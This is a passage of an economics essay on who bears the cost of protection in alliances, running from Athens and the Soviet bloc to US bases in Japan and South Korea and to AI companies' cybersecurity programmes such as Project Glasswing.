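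Most of the dispute is about machinery prices of this kind. Crane (1988), in *Soviet Economic Policy Towards Eastern Europe*, estimates $110 billion (in 1984 dollars) for 1970 to 1984 and considers the Marrese and Vanous figures an upper bound. One reason is a check by the economist Dietz. The Soviet Union should have gained most from higher oil prices in its trade with the West, because oil and other fuels made up a larger share of its exports there. The Marrese and Vanous exchange rates imply that it would have gained more from trading with Eastern Europe at world prices, which is hard to believe.

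Even the upper estimate is only about 3.5% of the CIA's figure for Soviet defence costs over the same 15 years, but it is about 18% of the figure for the allies' costs. A discount that Moscow could easily afford may therefore have offset a good part of the allies' defence costs.

The economists also disagree about why the discount existed. Vanous and Marrese think Moscow was paying for the loyalty of the ruling parties, which brought it military bases, a buffer against the West and votes in international bodies. Others think the odd prices came from the trading bloc itself. Energy was fairly plentiful there and capital scarce, so oil would be cheap and machines expensive even if Moscow intended no subsidy. If that is right, Eastern European countries should have traded with one another at similarly odd prices.

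Crane found that differences between countries in capital and energy supplies predicted the pattern of subsidies fairly well. He also observed that Moscow didn't increase Poland's trade subsidy faster than those of calmer countries in 1980 and 1981, when Polish loyalty was most in doubt. But his explanation is still partly political, since the Soviet leaders could have ended the arrangement and didn't, probably because they feared that a sudden rise in energy prices would cause unrest.

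There is little evidence that the subsidies led allies to put more into defence. The political scientist William Reisinger found that allies with larger subsidies in dollars devoted more of their output to defence. But when Crane measured the subsidies as a share of each ally's economy, the relationship was too weak to rule out chance.

Eastern European officials could feel exploited despite this subsidy. The Soviet Union raised its oil price after 1975, though more slowly than the world price rose, so by the mid-1980s its allies were shipping almost 50% more goods for the same amount of imports. In another paper, CIA analysts described both a growing net flow of resources out of Eastern Europe and an implicit Soviet subsidy.

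The fall in output after the bloc broke up suggests that the arrangement had been valuable. *Making Sense of the Soviet Trade Shock in Eastern Europe* attributes all of Hungary's fall, about 60% of Czechoslovakia's and a quarter to a third of Poland's to the loss of Soviet trade. These estimates include the loss of both customers and cheap imports, so they don't measure the subsidy alone.

### Why force did not collect more

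Bunce (1985) reports in *The empire strikes back* that Moscow at first, just after the Second World War, extracted about as much from Eastern Europe as the United States gave Western Europe under the Marshall Plan. Eastern European leaders owed their positions to Stalin and could not easily refuse him.

After Stalin's death in 1953, unrest in East Germany, Hungary and Poland showed how little support their leaders had at home. Bunce argues that this weakness gave them more bargaining power with Moscow. A Polish leader could warn that falling living standards might bring down the government and that the unrest might spread to the Soviet Union. Moscow could not risk testing such a warning, so it gave emergency aid and sold raw materials cheaply, and this support became routine. A Soviet threat to abandon an ally was therefore as weak as the economic model of alliances predicts, even though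 Soviet leaders could remove the governments they subsidised.

The Soviets also had reason to avoid strong allied armies. Crane recounts that they disbanded the Hungarian army after the revolt of 1956, and that a purge of the Czechoslovak officer corps followed the Soviet invasion of 1968. Syria and India received some advanced Soviet aircraft before the Warsaw Pact allies did. Athens had avoided this problem by taking silver from its allies instead of ships. Moscow could have asked for money too, but its allies would have had to take it from consumers, and Moscow feared cuts in living standards.

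Soviet officials were also poor at bargaining. Stone, who studied archives in Moscow, Warsaw and Prague, argues that Soviet negotiators tried many times to reduce the trade subsidy and that their Eastern European counterparts consistently outmanoeuvred them. Crane's description of the machinery trade suggests how this could happen. The officials who agreed thousands of separate prices did not work for the factories that would use the machines, and those factories were so short of equipment that they accepted whatever they received.

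The Soviet Union's allies may not have been free-riding, because they may not have wanted its protection. The CIA thought NATO seemed a remote threat to Eastern Europeans, and the only foreign armies to invade Hungary or Czechoslovakia after 1945 came from their own side. A Hungarian minister who kept the military budget down may have been avoiding paying for something Hungary didn't want. If the Soviet Union had withdrawn, such a minister might have spent even less.

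### Exclusion, taxation and the trend

The partners fall into four groups, because Britain dealt so differently with India and the self-governing colonies.

| Protector and partners | Could it exclude non-payers? | Could it tax them? | Did its share rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens and its allies | Hardly: a fleet that kept Persia out of the Aegean protected every island | Yes, while its navy was strong | Its share of the fighting did; its share of the money probably didn't |
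| Britain and the self-governing colonies | Only partly: British trade used the same sea lanes | No | No sign of it by 1914 |
| Britain and India | No: it wanted to keep India | Yes | Unclear |
| Soviet Union and its allies | No: they were its buffer against the West | Yes under Stalin, much less later | Yes, from 82% in 1970 to 85% in 1984 |

None of the three powers could easily leave a partner undefended, since each wanted the partner's territory, trade or loyalty. They could instead tax their partners, and this worked on those that were unable to resist. Snidal's coercive hegemon, which makes small states pay for the order it provides, has therefore existed. But Snidal left the cost of collecting out of his simple arithmetic. Athens paid for sieges, and the Soviet Union paid for garrisons and subsidised oil, in addition to the cost of the defence that the tribute or the allied armies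 were supposed to provide.

These cases are not a random sample, so they can't show how often coercion works. All three powers also lost their empires, and a study of only fallen empires will find signs of strain in every one. But the Soviet Union shows that power over allies is not enough to make them carry an equal burden, and Athens shows that small allies don't always leave the largest to pay.

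Comparisons within one empire are more informative because the protector stays the same. Britain got far more from India than from Canada, relative to their means, and Moscow took more from Eastern Europe in 1950 than in 1980. But other factors also differed in each case. Canada could feel safe without the Royal Navy because it had the United States as a neighbour, and the Eastern European revolts that made Moscow more cautious had not yet happened in 1950.

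## What protection costs the protector and what it brings back

The United States had about 24,500 soldiers in South Korea in 2024. The Center for International Policy's *The True Cost of the U.S. Military in South Korea* estimates that keeping them there cost American taxpayers $5.58 billion that year, after South Korea's contributions. But the United States would save that much only by disbanding the units. If it kept them in service at home, it would still have to pay and feed them, and would save only the extra cost of stationing them in Korea. By the same report's figures, that is about $25,000 per soldier a year, or roughly $0.6 billion for the whole garrison.

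The cost of an alliance is what the protector would save without it, which budgets don't record. If the army would need those soldiers anyway, perhaps for a war with China, the smaller figure is the right one. If it needs them only because of North Korea, the cost is the larger figure plus the price of their weapons, which that figure leaves out.

### Moving the troops home

*U.S. Overseas Military Posture* (Lostumbo, McNerney and colleagues 2013), an independent study ordered by Congress, found that keeping a soldier abroad costs more than keeping one at home, even after the host country's contributions. Yet the most the United States could save by cutting its presence abroad was about $3 billion a year, less than 1% of its military budget, with most of the savings coming from Europe. Returning units might need new barracks, and rotating other units abroad to replace them could use up the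 savings.

The limit is so low partly because the study assumed that the United States would keep its 2012 strategy, which included troops in the most threatened places and missile defences for allies. The study shows how much cheaper the same commitments could be. A government that gave up the commitments could also disband units and save much more.

### What one more ally adds to the budget

Another approach is to measure how a country's whole military budget changes as it gains allies, instead of adding up the costs of individual bases. This can include the cost of forces that a protector keeps at home to defend someone else. Joshua Alley and Matthew Fuhrmann used this approach in 2021 to study American military spending from 1947 to 2019. They estimated that each new alliance commitment added between $11 billion and $21 billion to the annual budget.

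The estimate supports the view that allies are expensive, because the protector has to reassure them and deter their enemies while the allies free-ride or take reckless risks. The opposing view is that allies are a bargain, because they supply forces of their own and help keep the peace, which saves the protector from costly wars.

The estimate of $11 billion to $21 billion a year per alliance can't be the average for all American alliances. By some counts the United States has more than 50 formal allies, according to the Stimson Center's *Fit for Purpose?*. Fifty alliances would cost $550 billion a year at the low end and $1.05 trillion at the high end, more than the entire 2025 American military budget of $980 billion. Protecting West Germany probably cost far more than protecting Montenegro does.

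In *Estimating Alliance Costs* (2022), Cooley, Nexon and colleagues debate the estimate with Alley and Fuhrmann. In a separate essay, Nexon objects more generally to counting alliances instead of asking how much the United States commits to each.

Another difficulty is that the United States acquired many of its allies between 1947 and the mid-1950s, just as the Cold War began and the Korean War more than tripled its military budget. Fear of the Soviet Union could have produced both the alliances and the spending. A statistical model can adjust for wars and threats, but this one had only 73 annual budgets from a single country. Alliances quite likely raise American spending by more than the cost of the bases, but the amount is very uncertain.

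### What Japan and South Korea pay

Host-nation support is the easiest return to measure. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, compared both sides' payments for 2016 to 2019 in *Burden Sharing* (2021). The American military's own costs were $20.9 billion in Japan and $13.4 billion in South Korea. Japan contributed $12.6 billion and South Korea $5.8 billion, in cash or in kind, for things like local workers, construction and utilities. These totals exclude the taxes both countries waived and the rent they did not charge for land.

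Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Pays Most of Shared Defense Costs with Japan, South Korea* adds each ally's payments to the American ones and finds that the United States paid 62% of the total in Japan and 70% in South Korea. The Center for International Policy subtracts South Korea's payments from the American figure, as if they reimbursed the Pentagon. GAO's figures for the United States cover money from the armed services' own funds, so adding is probably right. If so, the Center's estimate for 2024 is about $0.9 billion too low.

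Japan's agreement to help pay for the US forces it hosts expires in March 2027, and the two governments want to settle a new five-year deal by the end of 2026. Japan now pays about ¥211 billion a year and plans to offer more than ¥300 billion, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Japonya, ülkede konuşlu ABD güçleri için yıllık katkı payını yükseltmeyi planlıyor*. Japan Today's *U.S. demands Japan triple troop-hosting costs to ¥3 tril over 5 years* reports that the Trump administration wants over ¥3 trillion over the five years, about twice Japan's offer. A later report from the newspaper Nikkei, relayed in *Вашингтон требует от Токио утроить расходы на базы США* (Гордеев, 2026), puts the American demand above ¥4 trillion. The talks were in their final stage in early December, and *US demand of troop funding exposes Tokyo’s anxiety* (Da, 2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, described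 it as uncertain whether they would finish on time.

Japan put off the previous round of talks until Trump had left office, but this time he has two more years in his term. South Korea had already signed its current agreement in 2024, which set its payment for 2026 at about 1.52 trillion won and tied later increases to consumer prices.

These sums matter more to the hosts than to the American budget. At 150 yen to the dollar, tripling Japan's payment would bring in another $2.8 billion a year. That is more than half of what GAO found the United States was spending in Japan each year, but only 0.3% of the American military budget.

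Allies have paid far more when they wanted a particular war. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Japan, Germany and others covered roughly $54 billion of the $61 billion the 1991 Gulf War cost the United States.

### Bases, weapons and soldiers

In that war, allied aircraft flew less than 15% of the missions, but American aircraft depended heavily on runways in Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the smaller Gulf states. *Allies and Access* (Carson, Metz and Poast, 2025) argues that permission to use such bases is an overlooked contribution. Without it, the United States would need more aircraft carriers and long-range weapons to fight the same wars, or would not fight them at all. Defence budgets don't show this help. Access also let American intelligence services listen to Soviet missile tests from the Turkish coast.

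An ally can withdraw access when the protector most wants it. Turkey refused to let American troops invade Iraq from its territory in 2003, and several NATO members restricted the use of bases during the Iran war of 2026. In *Are US Military Bases Overseas Crucial Assets or Risky Liabilities?*, Blankenship expects hosts that feel threatened, such as Poland, to be more reliable than those that take American troops in exchange for aid or favours. Preble, another contributor, wants most of the bases closed. He argues that they make wars easier to start, since troops within an enemy's range give presidents a reason to strike first. If he is right, some of the apparent benefit of access is a drawback for the protector.

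Allies' arms purchases bring the protector less than the sale price. If an ally buys American jets for $10 billion and they cost $9 billion to build, the direct gain is $1 billion, because the workers and materials could have made something else. Longer production runs may also make the Pentagon's own jets cheaper.

Some allies have lost soldiers fighting alongside the United States. Denmark lost more than 40 in Afghanistan, about as many relative to its population as the United States did. France and Germany stayed out of the Vietnam and Iraq wars, and The Bulwark's *Now Is No Time to Abandon Our Allies* objects to calling them free-riders for staying out. The objection is fair, because those wars increased American military spending but gave the two countries little they wanted.

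### Lake's bargain

The political scientist David Lake thinks such contributions belong to a larger exchange. In *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), he describes a kind of contract in which a dominant state provides security and accepts some limits on its own power, while a subordinate state gives up some of its freedom in foreign policy. The subordinate can then manage with a smaller army. On this view, low defence spending is part of what the ally gets in return for its obedience.

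One of Lake's measures of a country's subordination to the United States was the number of American troops there relative to its population. More subordinate countries spent a smaller share of their output on defence and were more likely to join American-led coalitions. Free-riding would explain the low spending but not why these countries joined the coalitions. A simpler explanation than a trade of protection for support is that governments that share Washington's view of the world both invite its troops and join its wars.

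If allies defer in exchange for protection, they should defer less when they get less protection. In July 2025, RAND, an American research organisation, described a study of what West Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan did after limited American withdrawals in the 1960s and 1970s. They tended to spend more on defence and worked more closely with their neighbours, but stayed aligned with the United States. This counts against a strict exchange of protection for deference, though all four still had some American protection to lose. South Korea also started a nuclear weapons programme and abandoned it only under strong American pressure.

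Some critics agree that there is a bargain but think it is a bad one for the United States. Defense Priorities' *The U.S. alliance system is based on an early Cold War balance* argues that Washington deliberately kept its allies dependent and that the benefits no longer justify the cost. The Cato Institute's *Uncle Sucker* objects that defenders of alliances appeal to benefits that are hard to measure, which makes any accounting seem pointless.

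The second complaint is serious. Mastro (2025), in testimony to the US Senate, said that allies vote with the United States in international bodies and that security commitments have given it leverage in trade talks with South Korea and Australia. But nobody has convincingly estimated what a vote is worth, and like-minded countries might have voted the same way without an alliance. The refusals during the Iran war are just as hard to interpret. They may show that protection does little to make allies obey, or that allies think their obligations don't extend to a war on which nobody consulted them.

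### Do the alliances pay for themselves in trade?

The effect on trade is easier to price. RAND's *Economic Benefits of U.S. Overseas Security Commitments Appear to Outweigh Costs* (2016) used data on troops and treaties over many years to compare what the United States would save by withdrawing with what it would lose. It estimated that doubling the number of U.S. security treaties would raise American trade by 34%, and that doubling troop commitments would raise it by up to 15%, depending on the branch of the armed forces.

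The economists Daniel Egel and Howard Shatz based their estimate of the savings on an 80% cut in commitments, which they assumed would let the military budget fall from 3.2% to 2.5% of GDP. That would free $126 billion a year and might raise GDP by $139 billion. They based their estimate of the losses on a cut of only 50%, because they did not trust their data for anything larger. They estimated that this smaller cut would reduce trade by up to $577 billion a year and GDP by $490 billion, about three and a half times the GDP gain from the larger cut. Mastro's testimony presented the $126 billion and the $577 billion as if both came from the 80% cut.

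The result depends heavily on how much GDP a country loses when it loses trade. Egel and Shatz assume that each lost dollar of trade reduces output by 85 cents. But a country that stops importing a machine can use the money to make or buy another one, so it loses only what it gained from the better deal. In the earlier tariff example, the hegemon imported 30 units at a price of 70, worth 2,100, and gained 450 from the trade, or 21 cents per dollar of imports.

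At that rate, losing $577 billion in trade would cost about $124 billion. Cutting commitments by half might save $79 billion, if savings shrink in proportion, so the alliances would still narrowly pay for themselves. But if half of the link between treaties and trade exists because the United States allies itself with countries it would trade with anyway, the loss would be $62 billion, and the alliances would not pay for themselves. RAND's comparison makes it plausible that trade covers much of the cost of protection, but the claim that it covers the cost more than three times over is much too strong.

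Safe shipping is another possible return. In a chapter for AEI, a Washington think tank, the economist Michael Strain points out that firms would pay much more to move goods if every convoy had to hire its own protection. In 2024 the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen allied with Iran, damaged more than 40 ships near a route that carries 12% of world trade. But much of that cargo travels between Asia and Europe, so safe shipping there largely benefits countries that don't pay for the US Navy.

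### The dollar and the security umbrella

The largest private return may be financial. In *America's Global Advantage* (2010), Carla Norrlöf argues that the United States gains more than its partners from the order it leads, because its military power, its huge market and the dollar strengthen one another. Foreigners who want to hold dollars lend to Americans at low interest rates, so the country can import more than it exports for decades. The book develops Russett's 1985 argument about private gains.

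Daniel Drezner doubted how much of this comes from military power. In *Military Primacy Doesn't Pay (Nearly As Much As You Think)* (2013), Drezner examined three ways it might:

- Private investors might prefer the safest country, but there was little evidence that military superiority attracts them.
- Protected governments might give the protector money or favours. The evidence for this was good only for periods with two rival superpowers.
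- A stable world economy benefits the hegemon along with everyone else. This had the best support, but military strength played only a secondary part in it.

West Germany is a good example of what a protector gets back. In 1967, while American politicians were discussing troop cuts, the head of West Germany's central bank promised in writing not to exchange the bank's dollars for gold.

*Portfolio Choice, Military Protection, and Exorbitant Privilege* (Cavallino, Jimenez and Rebucci, 2026) gives protection a larger role than earlier work did. In its model, an ally's government buys protection by subsidising American ownership of local firms, so that Americans would lose money if an enemy conquered the country. The higher return it must offer to attract these investors is the price of the protection. The government also encourages its own citizens to hold American bonds. The ally then spends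 less on defence and the United States spends more, but both end up better off.

The evidence for this is still preliminary. In a small group of countries, American investment predicted where American troops went, especially outside NATO. Countries with more American investment also spent less on their own defence, but that result weakened in estimates that allowed for trends common to all the countries. Part of the high American return may also be ordinary compensation for risk, since Americans tend to own foreign companies while foreigners hold safe American bonds.

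In 2019, Barry Eichengreen, Arnaud Mehl and Livia Chițu studied the foreign reserves of 19 countries before the First World War and found that an alliance greatly increased the share of reserves a country held in its partner's currency. They calculated that if the United States withdrew from its alliances, its long-term interest rates could rise by as much as 0.8 percentage points. On a federal debt of roughly $30 trillion, that would eventually cost $240 billion a year, about a quarter of the military budget. This is an upper estimate, and it is based on alliances from the gold standard era.

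Stephen Miran accepts the link between protection and the dollar but concludes that the allies owe more. In a November 2024 paper, which Cavallino and colleagues quote, Miran wrote that the United States provides "a global defense shield to liberal democracies" and gets the benefits and burdens of reserve status in exchange. Miran thinks the main burden is that foreign demand for dollar assets keeps the dollar too strong, which hurts American exporters and factories.

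In April 2025, Miran, then chairman of President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, described the security umbrella and the dollar as global public goods and suggested how other countries could pay for them. They could accept American tariffs without retaliating, open their markets, buy more American weapons, build factories in the United States, or send money to the Treasury.

Critics dispute this diagnosis. The economist Maurice Obstfeld argued in 2025 that the dollar's reserve role does not drive the American trade deficit, and pointed instead to low saving in the United States, including government borrowing. Strain's chapter lists cheaper borrowing among the advantages of military hegemons, so the foreign demand for dollar assets that Miran calls a burden also saves American taxpayers money.

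In Cavallino and colleagues' model, a strong dollar and a trade deficit are part of how the United States is paid for protection. Americans can import more than they export because they earn so much on their investments abroad. If the model is right, Miran is asking the allies to pay twice. But the Americans who own foreign shares are mostly not the ones who lost factory jobs. The most persuasive part of Miran's case is that the country as a whole may gain while many of its citizens lose, as in the British Empire.

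A fee could also reduce the benefit it was meant to charge for. A central bank charged for holding dollars can buy euros or gold instead, which would make American borrowing more expensive.

### Can unshared costs weaken the protector?

Gilpin expected the cost of protection to weaken a dominant power by reducing its investment. To see how large this effect might be, suppose the United States saved 1% of its output every year and invested all of it at a return of 10%. That would add about 0.1% to output each year. The table applies this calculation to several estimates, ignoring compounding and depreciation.

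| What changes | Annual saving, share of US output | Gain in output after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper basing, same commitments (2013) | 0.02% | 0.05% |
| Equal defence burdens across NATO (2025) | 0.4% | 1% |
| Commitments cut by 80% (2016) | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Equal defence burdens across NATO (2014) | 1.2% | 3% |
| No alliances, at $11 billion for each of 50 | 1.8% | 4.5% |

Even the loss in the last row equals little more than two years of normal growth, spread over 25 years. That is real but not enough to bring down a great power. The table also leaves out everything the alliances bring in, and it assumes that the government would invest the savings. Nexon (2017), in *The Downsides of Burden Sharing*, points out that when allies take on more of the burden, the economy benefits only if the money saved moves to more productive uses, and that Trump planned to spend more on the military.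 A return well above 10%, or a financial crisis caused by military debt, would make the loss larger.

There is also little sign that the costs are growing faster than the American economy. The US defence burden has fallen for decades. In South Korea, by the Center for International Policy's figures, the net American cost rose by 34% between 2016 and 2024, while prices rose by about 31% and the dollar value of American output by more than half. South Korea's contribution fell from $1.20 billion to $0.87 billion, which fits the complaint about free-riding, but the cost to the United States still shrank relative to its income.

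Commitments can grow for reasons other than free-riding. In the discussion with Blankenship and Preble, Nathan Freier describes how America's regional military commands kept expanding their access because Washington's global strategy kept expanding and officials felt vulnerable after the September 2001 attacks. More generous allies would have made this expansion cheaper, but might also have encouraged more of it.

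Whether protection pays for itself depends most on how much smaller the American armed forces would be without allies. The estimates here run from about $3 billion a year, if the United States kept its commitments and only based its troops more cheaply, to $550 billion or more. If the true figure is near RAND's $126 billion, trade and cheap borrowing may well cover it. If it is near $550 billion, half of the commitments would cost $275 billion. The $577 billion of trade they support would cover that only if losing a dollar of trade reduced output by at least 48 cents, more than twice the rate in the tariff example. Past withdrawals give only limited evidence of how much the forces would shrink. When Nixon brought an infantry division home from South Korea in 1971, the army disbanded it, but the army was already shrinking as the Vietnam War wound down.

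## Security that leading AI developers already supply to others

A few AI companies have begun to supply security to outsiders, and it is easier to see who pays for each part of the work than in a military budget. The main example is Project Glasswing, which the American company Anthropic started in April 2026. Anthropic had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company withheld the model from the public and let selected organisations use it to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool.

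### What Anthropic gives and what it costs

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations received access. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic added about 150 more in June, in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each new organisation had to meet security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

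Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change. The credits give free use of the model and are valued at its selling price, which at launch was $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output.

A gift of $100 million in credits may cost Anthropic less than $100 million. Suppose the computing behind it costs $40 million. If the partners would otherwise have bought nothing, Anthropic loses $40 million. If they would have paid full price, it loses the $100 million in revenue. Apple and Microsoft could have afforded to pay.

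The price has also fallen quickly. Dawn's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* gives $10 and $50 for the next version in June, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives $8 and $40 for a later one. Tokens that cost $100 million at launch would now cost $32 million, a drop of about two-thirds within a year, whereas Gilpin expected protection to become more expensive. The total bill may not shrink, though, because attackers will get cheaper models too and Anthropic keeps adding recipients.

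In August Anthropic promised another $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). StateScoop reports up to $15 million more for state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Counting credits at full price, these and the earlier commitments total up to $154 million. Anthropic roughly estimates that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, so preventing about 1/3,200 of one year's losses would cover the commitments. But most of that benefit would go to others, and in Olson and Zeckhauser's model a supplier that counts only its own benefit provides too little.

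### Finding flaws became cheap, but fixing them did not

In May, Anthropic published an update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), which reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Outsiders can't check that total, because partners keep flaws secret until they have repaired them. Mozilla gave a more concrete result, reporting that it had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

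Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the projects' maintainers, who are often volunteers, and they had fixed 75. The usual 90-day period for fixes had only begun, but Anthropic acknowledged that it was also adding to an overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

Later figures cover flaws of every severity. The table compares the May and November versions of Anthropic's dashboard. The May figures come from Openwall (2026), which quoted the dashboard, and eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*, which reported on it. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026). The last two rows are calculated from these figures.

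| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers had repaired a larger share of the reported flaws by November, but the backlog had tripled. The November totals leave out many duplicates, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), so reporting probably grew even faster than the table shows. Checking had also fallen behind, and outside security firms had reviewed only about one in six of the candidates.

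Patrick Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) counts far fewer repairs: 217, only 15 of them since September. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of the figures, traces the gap to two ways of counting. Anthropic's public ledger marks 217 findings as fixed, while the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they replied to the report.

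Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that turned out to be the same flaw as another of its own findings. Garrity also treated the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first, but the definition doesn't support that reading.

His complaint about the extra work is stronger. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the model's findings to maintainers who sign up, without a human reviewing them first. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had the staff to review only about 6,000.

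Early experience with these reports varies. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which specialists examined 97 serious findings and rejected only one as invalid, though 11 duplicated known issues or other findings. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, which makes widely used encryption software, said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people, and sometimes better.

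Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, benefited less. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), 19 of the first 34 reports Stenberg analysed described no security flaw, six described minor ones, and nine were still awaiting a verdict. If judging a report takes three hours, Stenberg spent 75 hours on the 25 settled reports to learn of six minor flaws.

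Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets a policy of pacing reports to what maintainers can handle. Its *OSS Scanner* accordingly recommends the scanner only to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This spares overwhelmed maintainers more work, but the projects with the least spare labour get the least from the service.

Companies repair their own code faster than open-source projects do. Anthropic said in May that business customers of its scanning tool, Claude Security, had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using one of Anthropic's publicly available models. It attributed this largely to the businesses owning the code they were fixing. A business can assign its own staff to a repair, while an open-source repair usually depends on a volunteer. The business also keeps much of the benefit, so it has a reason to pay for the repair, as allies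 do in the joint-product model of alliances.

In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### Who can share the benefits

The parts of Glasswing differ in whether Anthropic can keep outsiders from benefiting.

| Part of the programme | Who pays | Who benefits | Type of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the restricted model | Anthropic while the credits last, then the user | Organisations that Anthropic approves | Club good |
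| A patched open-source library | Anthropic for the search, maintainers for most of the repair | Anyone who installs the new version | Public good |
| A patched commercial product | Mostly its owner | The owner and its customers | Partly private, partly a club good |
| Revenue, reputation and experience | Anthropic, through the programme | Anthropic | Private gain |

Anthropic controls who can use the model, and payment alone doesn't secure access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security teams that qualify. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) explains that other customers can pay for the model's findings without using it directly. Exclusion is part of the protection, because a member with bad intentions could use the model to attack everyone else, whereas a NATO ally doesn't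 become dangerous in this way by underpaying.

Anthropic has made it easier for its partners to share what they learn. The original agreements included confidentiality terms because partners feared that attackers would use their findings. The Reuters reporter Babu writes that partners may now pass information to other companies, governments, maintainers and the press, provided they follow responsible disclosure norms. A warning about one flaw can then help thousands of organisations that are not partners.

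A patch protects only the computers whose owners install it. No matter how much Anthropic spends on finding flaws, it cannot install updates for a hospital that has put them off for a year. This situation is close to Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, particularly when one neglected computer lets an attacker into a whole network.

Companies that build products on open-source code and leave its repair to volunteers are better described as free-riders than the maintainers, who do much of the hardest work. Anthropic benefits from this work too. It said in its May update that much of its own infrastructure runs on the projects it scanned, so the programme partly serves the company's own interests.

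### When one party's effort brings in others

Some companies organised new security efforts, whereas free-riders would be expected to cut their own and leave the work to Anthropic. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) describes Athena, a group of two dozen companies that by late June had processed over 20,000 findings and written more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects. Many of its members also take part in Glasswing or in OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. The Linux Foundation set up another coalition, Akrites, with a shared team to respond to security incidents.

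In the alliance model, one country's ships can replace another's, but finding a software flaw doesn't replace the work of repairing it. When Anthropic finds a flaw in a library that a bank relies on, the bank has more reason to help pay for the repair, especially if attackers may soon find the same flaw. The companies that need the repair can still free-ride on one another, since each would prefer that another company pay.

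Access to some repair work is also restricted. Poireault (2026), in *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, reports that the software company Red Hat has opened the project's clearinghouse to all its customers. Red Hat can charge for that service even if the underlying code is free, which gives it a private reason to do the work.

OpenAI also supplies security tools. In May it introduced a version of its GPT-5.5 model for cybersecurity research, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. In September it announced subsidised access for water systems, electricity providers and local governments, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). Neither company has left this work to the other, but the alliance model doesn't describe their motives well. The two companies compete for customers, and a utility that learns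 to use one company's model may later buy more from it.

For that reason, these programmes are weak evidence of what a dominant AI actor would do. A company without rivals would have less need to attract users with free security, and it could charge them more once they depended on it. Glasswing is also less than a year old. In June Anthropic expected many competitors to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, so its technical lead may be brief.

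### What governments contribute

Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) describes cuts to the budget and staff of CISA, the American agency that would normally help operators of critical infrastructure respond to a model like Mythos. The Trump administration made those cuts before Anthropic offered any credits, so Glasswing can't have caused them, but Anthropic's help could make it easier to leave them in place. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that Congress should fund open-source security, smaller businesses and local utilities.

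Governments also pay institutes to test new AI models. In 2023 Britain gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. In 2024 the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for an American counterpart. Both are start-up budgets that cover much more than cybersecurity.

The British institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistep cyberattacks. Anthropic cited the result in its May update. A published test is a public good that rival companies and other governments can use too. This test also gave an American company independent evidence of its model's ability, partly at British taxpayers' expense. Britain gets a private benefit in return, because its officials gain expertise and can ask about details that published summaries omit.

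Developers have also pooled some money for research. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists started an AI Safety Fund with just over $10 million. That is about a tenth of the credits Anthropic later offered for Glasswing, although a dollar of cash for researchers isn't equivalent to a dollar of free model use. The fund's total also doesn't show how much each company contributed.

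### Copying the leader

A competitor can also benefit from a leader's spending against the leader's wishes. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported that month. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, so a competitor can benefit from the leader's research without paying for all of it.

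Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on a model, and a follower buys $20 million worth of the model's answers and saves $200 million on its own research. The leader has been paid for the answers, but the follower has saved ten times what it spent. The leader can close suspicious accounts, though it will sometimes block honest customers or miss a buyer who uses false names. The follower doesn't help pay for screening customers either.

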